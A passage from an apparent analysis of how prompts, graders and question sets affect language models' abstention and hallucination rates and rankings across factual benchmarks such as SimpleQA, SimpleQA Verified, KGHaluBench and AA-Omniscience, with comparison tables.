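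There are good reasons to distrust the 0.12 figure. The bare-question rates run only from 1% to 12%, and a rate of 6% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 1 point, so much of the models' starting order could be due to chance. With only twelve models, the 95% interval around 0.12 runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.65. That interval also assumes the models are independent, but several come from the same family. The two OLMo 2 models account for 16 of the 26 reversals.

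The same table allows other comparisons that avoid some of these problems.

| Setups compared | Rank correlation, 12 models | Without the two OLMo 2 models |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question, then reply-format line | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| 75% rule, then 75% rule with reply-format line | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Bare question, then 75% rule | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Reply-format line, then the same line with the 75% rule | 0.87 | 0.79 |
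| Line with 50% rule, then line with 90% rule | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The second row is the strongest evidence for the reordering prediction. Abstention under the 75% rule alone ranges from 4% to 70%, so a narrow range cannot explain the low correlation, and removing the OLMo 2 models does not change the correlation. Adding the reply-format line reorders the models, as predicted, whether or not the prompt states a rule. Stating the rule or raising its threshold leaves the order mostly intact, so the prediction holds much less well for those changes.

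These are small open models with at most 32 billion parameters. There is less evidence on commercial models, but it is similar in direction. When Madhusudhan and colleagues tested three models on unanswerable exam items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved from last to first when the prompt stated consequences for errors. All three had started below 5%, so the original order was again partly noise.

Changing the scoring rule can reorder models even when their replies stay the same. In the SimpleQA Verified results of Haas and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 ranks ninth of 13 models by accuracy, fourth by net score and second by accuracy on attempted questions. Anyone comparing two leaderboards has to check that both rank by the same measure before looking for other reasons they disagree.

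Changing only the grader seems to affect the ranking of models less, since the same models abstained most in Moon's data even under the string-matching rule.

### One setup, different questions

A full test of the convergence prediction would run several factual benchmarks with their own setups and again with a common one. Haas and colleagues come close to this for two related question sets, SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified. They ran 13 models on both with standard settings and the same version of GPT-4.1 as grader, and reported how much each model's F-score changed. Subtracting that change from a model's SimpleQA Verified score gives its SimpleQA score. OpenAI's own published SimpleQA results provide a comparison in which the setups differ.

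The table shows F-scores for the five models that have results from both organisations, assuming both tested the same version of each. The first-column scores, except GPT-4o's, come from rounded percentages and could be off by about half a point.

| Model | SimpleQA, run by OpenAI | SimpleQA, run by Haas and colleagues | SimpleQA Verified, run by Haas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56 | 50.5 | 52.3 |
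| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 38.4 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 30 | 23.5 | 24.6 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 20.5 | 23.4 |
| GPT-5 nano | 15 | 13.7 | 14.4 |

Changing the tester while keeping SimpleQA's questions moved the scores by 3.5 points on average. Changing the question set while keeping the tester moved them by 2.0. A reader comparing OpenAI's published SimpleQA scores with the published SimpleQA Verified scores would see an average difference of 2.9 points. Using the same setup for both question sets therefore removes about a third of that difference.

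This modestly supports convergence. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini fall by about six points between testers on identical questions, which is too much for sampling error on a test of more than 4,000 questions. The published material does not show whether the grader, the reasoning effort, the limit on reply length or the model version caused the drop. The five models are in the same order in all three columns, so here the setup affected their levels and the gaps between them but not their order.

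Because SimpleQA Verified is drawn from SimpleQA, the two sets were bound to agree more than two independent benchmarks would. Their rank correlation across all 13 models is 0.99. However, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored significantly lower on the new set, by 3.5 to 4.4 points, and o4-mini scored 2.9 points higher. When Haas and colleagues chose which questions to keep, they favoured those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. This selection was certain to lower GPT-4o's score, and it may have lowered the newer Claude models' scores because they share some of their predecessor's gaps in knowledge.

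*AA-Omniscience* offers a second test with one prompt and one grader, this time across six subject areas. If setups caused most disagreement, the same models should lead everywhere. They do not:

- Claude Opus 4.1 leads in law, in software engineering, and in humanities and social sciences.
- GPT-5.1 leads in business.
- Grok 4 leads in health, and in science, engineering and mathematics.

Grok 4 Fast ranks sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain this difference. Ten repeated runs for a sample of models gave standard deviations below 0.005, which would be half a point on the benchmark's 200-point scale if the figure refers to the score before scaling. The rankings use net score, which reflects both knowledge and caution, and knowledge probably accounts for most of the difference between subjects.

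The disagreement nearly disappears when the questions come from the same mixture. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' October 2026 update to its own benchmark, reports a correlation of 0.991 between scores on the public and private questions across 86 models, with an average difference of 0.2 points. A common setup can therefore produce almost perfect agreement on similar questions and still leave clear differences between law and health.

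### Published rates side by side

*KGHaluBench* differs from the other benchmarks in almost every part of its setup. It picks random entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asks for an overview of about 200 words, including three details such as a person's occupation, place of birth and children. The prompt does not mention abstaining. A small language model labels refusals, deflections and claims not to recognise the entity as abstentions. A program then compares each remaining reply with a description of the entity and labels the reply a hallucination if the two are not similar enough.

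Replies that pass earn one point for each correct detail, up to three, and an abstention earns one point. Answering therefore scores higher on average than abstaining when a model would average more than one correct detail, but the prompt doesn't include this information. A model that declined every question would score about 33%, which is higher than the difficulty-adjusted scores of 6 of the 25 models.

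The next table lists abstention rates for models that appear on at least two benchmarks. The SimpleQA figures for GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and o4-mini come from OpenAI's system card, and Kalai and colleagues also quote those for GPT-5 mini and o4-mini. GPT-4o's SimpleQA rate comes from the original SimpleQA paper. Epoch AI measured Claude Haiku 4.5 on SimpleQA Verified, prompting it with only the question.

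| Model | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified | *KGHaluBench* | *AA-Omniscience* | Difference in prompts | Difference in grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 3.0% | – | – | None known | Revised template |
| o4-mini | 1% | 3.5% | – | – | None known | Revised template |
| GPT-5 nano | 58% | 57.8% | – | – | None known | Revised template |
| GPT-5 mini | 52% | 59.6% | 49.7% | – | Reply length | Different methods |
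| GPT-5 | 5% | 5.4% | 10.1% | at most 12% | Reply length, abstention line | Different methods |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 0.7% | 0.3% | – | Reply length | Different methods |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 1.1% | 2.0% | – | Reply length | Different methods |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 3.1% | 1.3% | – | Reply length | Different methods |
| DeepSeek R1 (0528) | – | 3.6% | 2.1% | – | Reply length | Different methods |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 66.1% | 49.4% | – | Reply length | Different methods |
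| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | – | 36.9% | at most 33% | Reply length, abstention line | Different methods |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 9.3% | at most 22% | Reply length, abstention line | Different methods |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | 82% | – | 58% | Abstention line | Partial answers separate |

The upper limits exist because *AA-Omniscience* has a fourth grade, "partially correct", for answers that are nearly complete but at the wrong level of detail. Its published measures give the shares of right and wrong answers, and the remainder combines partial answers with abstentions. For Opus 4.1, an accuracy of 36% and a net score of 4.8 imply that about 31% of answers were wrong, which leaves 33% partly answered or refused. The highest published refusal rate, 58%, almost certainly belongs to Claude Haiku 4.5, because its accuracy and hallucination rate leave 62% of questions refused or partly answered and no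 other model refused more than about 35%.

Small differences between published figures mean little. For example, Haiku 4.5's hallucination rate is 28% in the launch announcement from Artificial Analysis (2025) and 26% in the paper.

#### Which figures can be compared

The SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified columns can be compared directly, with some allowance for the revised grader and the choice of questions. For the five models with both figures, the two differ by 2.5 points on average and by 7.6 at most.

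SimpleQA Verified and KGHaluBench can be compared on how they rank models by abstention rate, but not on the rates themselves. Seven models appear in both, and their abstention rates have a rank correlation of 0.93. Only two pairs of adjacent models swap places. The two Gemini models have rates of 3.1% or below on both benchmarks, and GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 are practically tied on KGHaluBench.

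Error rates agree somewhat less, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between the SimpleQA Verified error rate and the share of all KGHaluBench replies that were entity-level hallucinations. That share is each model's entity-level hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions it answered. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 have the fewest errors on both benchmarks, mostly because they decline so many questions.

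The abstention rates on *AA-Omniscience* can be compared with one another but not with the other columns, because its prompt favours abstaining. Attempt rates for two of the newest models can be calculated from its leaderboard. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.1, at maximum effort, has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it was wrong on 22% of questions and gave a definite answer to about 90%. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If a is its accuracy and i its error rate, then a − i = 54 and i = 0.11 × (100 − a), so a is about 59% and i about 5%. It therefore gave a definite answer to about 63% of questions.

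Those two results used the same prompt, grader and questions, so the 27-point gap reflects the models and their settings. The gap also reverses the older pattern on SimpleQA Verified, where Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted nearly every question and Claude Opus 4 about a third. Expecting one developer's models to remain more cautious would have led to the wrong prediction here, although different benchmarks and prompts may account for some of the reversal.

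### Evidence against a pure artifact

Differences in setup don't fully explain abstention rates, because several models declined often on every benchmark in the table. GPT-5 mini declined 52%, 60% and 50% of questions on three benchmarks, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 66% and 49% on two, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% and 58%. GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and the two Gemini 2.5 models declined at most 12% on any benchmark in the table. KGHaluBench's labels for whole replies agreed with human judgement only 79% of the time, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain the gap of about 40 points between the two groups, because the errors would have to differ sharply from one group to the other.

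However, SimpleQA Verified and KGHaluBench may agree because neither prompt mentions abstaining. Moon's models changed order when the prompts differed in this respect. The correlation of 0.93 is evidence that different questions, reply lengths and graders change the order of these models very little, but it doesn't show what an abstention instruction would do. Both benchmarks may be measuring each model's default tendency to answer or abstain, which its developer trained into it.

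AA-Omniscience does include such a line, and some of the clearest conflicts involve it. On KGHaluBench, Grok 4 declined 9% of questions and GPT-5 declined 10%. On AA-Omniscience, where both answered 39% correctly, Grok 4 left up to 22% of questions without a definite answer and GPT-5 up to 12%. The opening example of gpt-oss-120b and Opus 4.1 fits this pattern. An instruction to prefer abstention may affect Grok 4 and Opus 4.1 more than the two OpenAI models. But AA-Omniscience also ran both OpenAI models at high reasoning effort and asks different kinds of questions, so we can't tell from these cases which difference caused the conflicts.

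Claude Haiku 4.5 is an exception, as it declined fewer questions with AA-Omniscience's line than with the bare question on SimpleQA Verified.

The abstention rate can change with the question set even when the setup stays the same. With the same 75% rule and grader, the released OLMo 3 7B abstained on 70% of Moon's mixture of TriviaQA and PopQA questions and on 88% of a sample from SimpleQA Verified. In Moon's other results, a confidence cutoff fitted on TriviaQA let through too many answers on PopQA.

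The question set can also change the gap between models. When Ling and colleagues added "Unknown" as an answer option to true/false logic problems from two datasets, GPT-5.4-nano abstained 31 points more often than Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on one dataset and 7 points more often on the other. All three models they tested ranked in the same order on both.

An update to *AA-Omniscience* similarly changed the ranking of the leading models. GPT-6 Astra had led with 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis then removed questions that had become too easy and warned that the resulting score changes did not mean that models had got worse. Fable 5.1 now scores 46 and is third, while Astra is no longer in the top three.

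Benchmarks also disagree because of differences in question difficulty, wrong reference answers and sampling error, which changing the prompt or grader would not remove.

### How much of each disagreement setup explains

Setup is the first explanation to check when two benchmarks report different abstention levels. One added line raised average abstention among Moon's checkpoints by 50 points, and Epoch's instruction to guess nearly eliminated abstention among the models Epoch retested. No change of question set described above moved the average that far. If one prompt encourages abstention and the other discourages it, that difference could explain the whole gap. When neither prompt mentions abstention, as in SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified, the levels are already within a few points of each other, leaving little for setup to explain.

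Whether benchmarks rank models differently depends on how close the models are. The division between cautious models and frequent guessers remained when the questions, reply length and grader changed, and differences in setup probably explain little of it as long as the prompts don't mention abstaining. Models within a few points of each other can swap places for almost any reason, including chance. An instruction about abstaining can change the order much more, at least among small open models, so a ranking from AA-Omniscience should not be expected to match one from a benchmark that gives only the question. There is too little evidence to estimate the size of this effect for large commercial models.

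The size of the gap between two models' decline rates carries over from one benchmark to another less well than any other result. Claude Sonnet 4 was more cautious than Gemini 2.5 Pro on both SimpleQA Verified and KGHaluBench, but its decline rate was 65 points higher on the first and 47 points higher on the second. A prompt can erase such a gap, as Epoch's did, or reverse it, as the reply-format line did for OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. Different questions can shrink it by three-quarters under the same setup. A published gap therefore applies to one benchmark and one prompt, and only rerunning both models on another benchmark's questions with the same prompt would show how much of it carries over.
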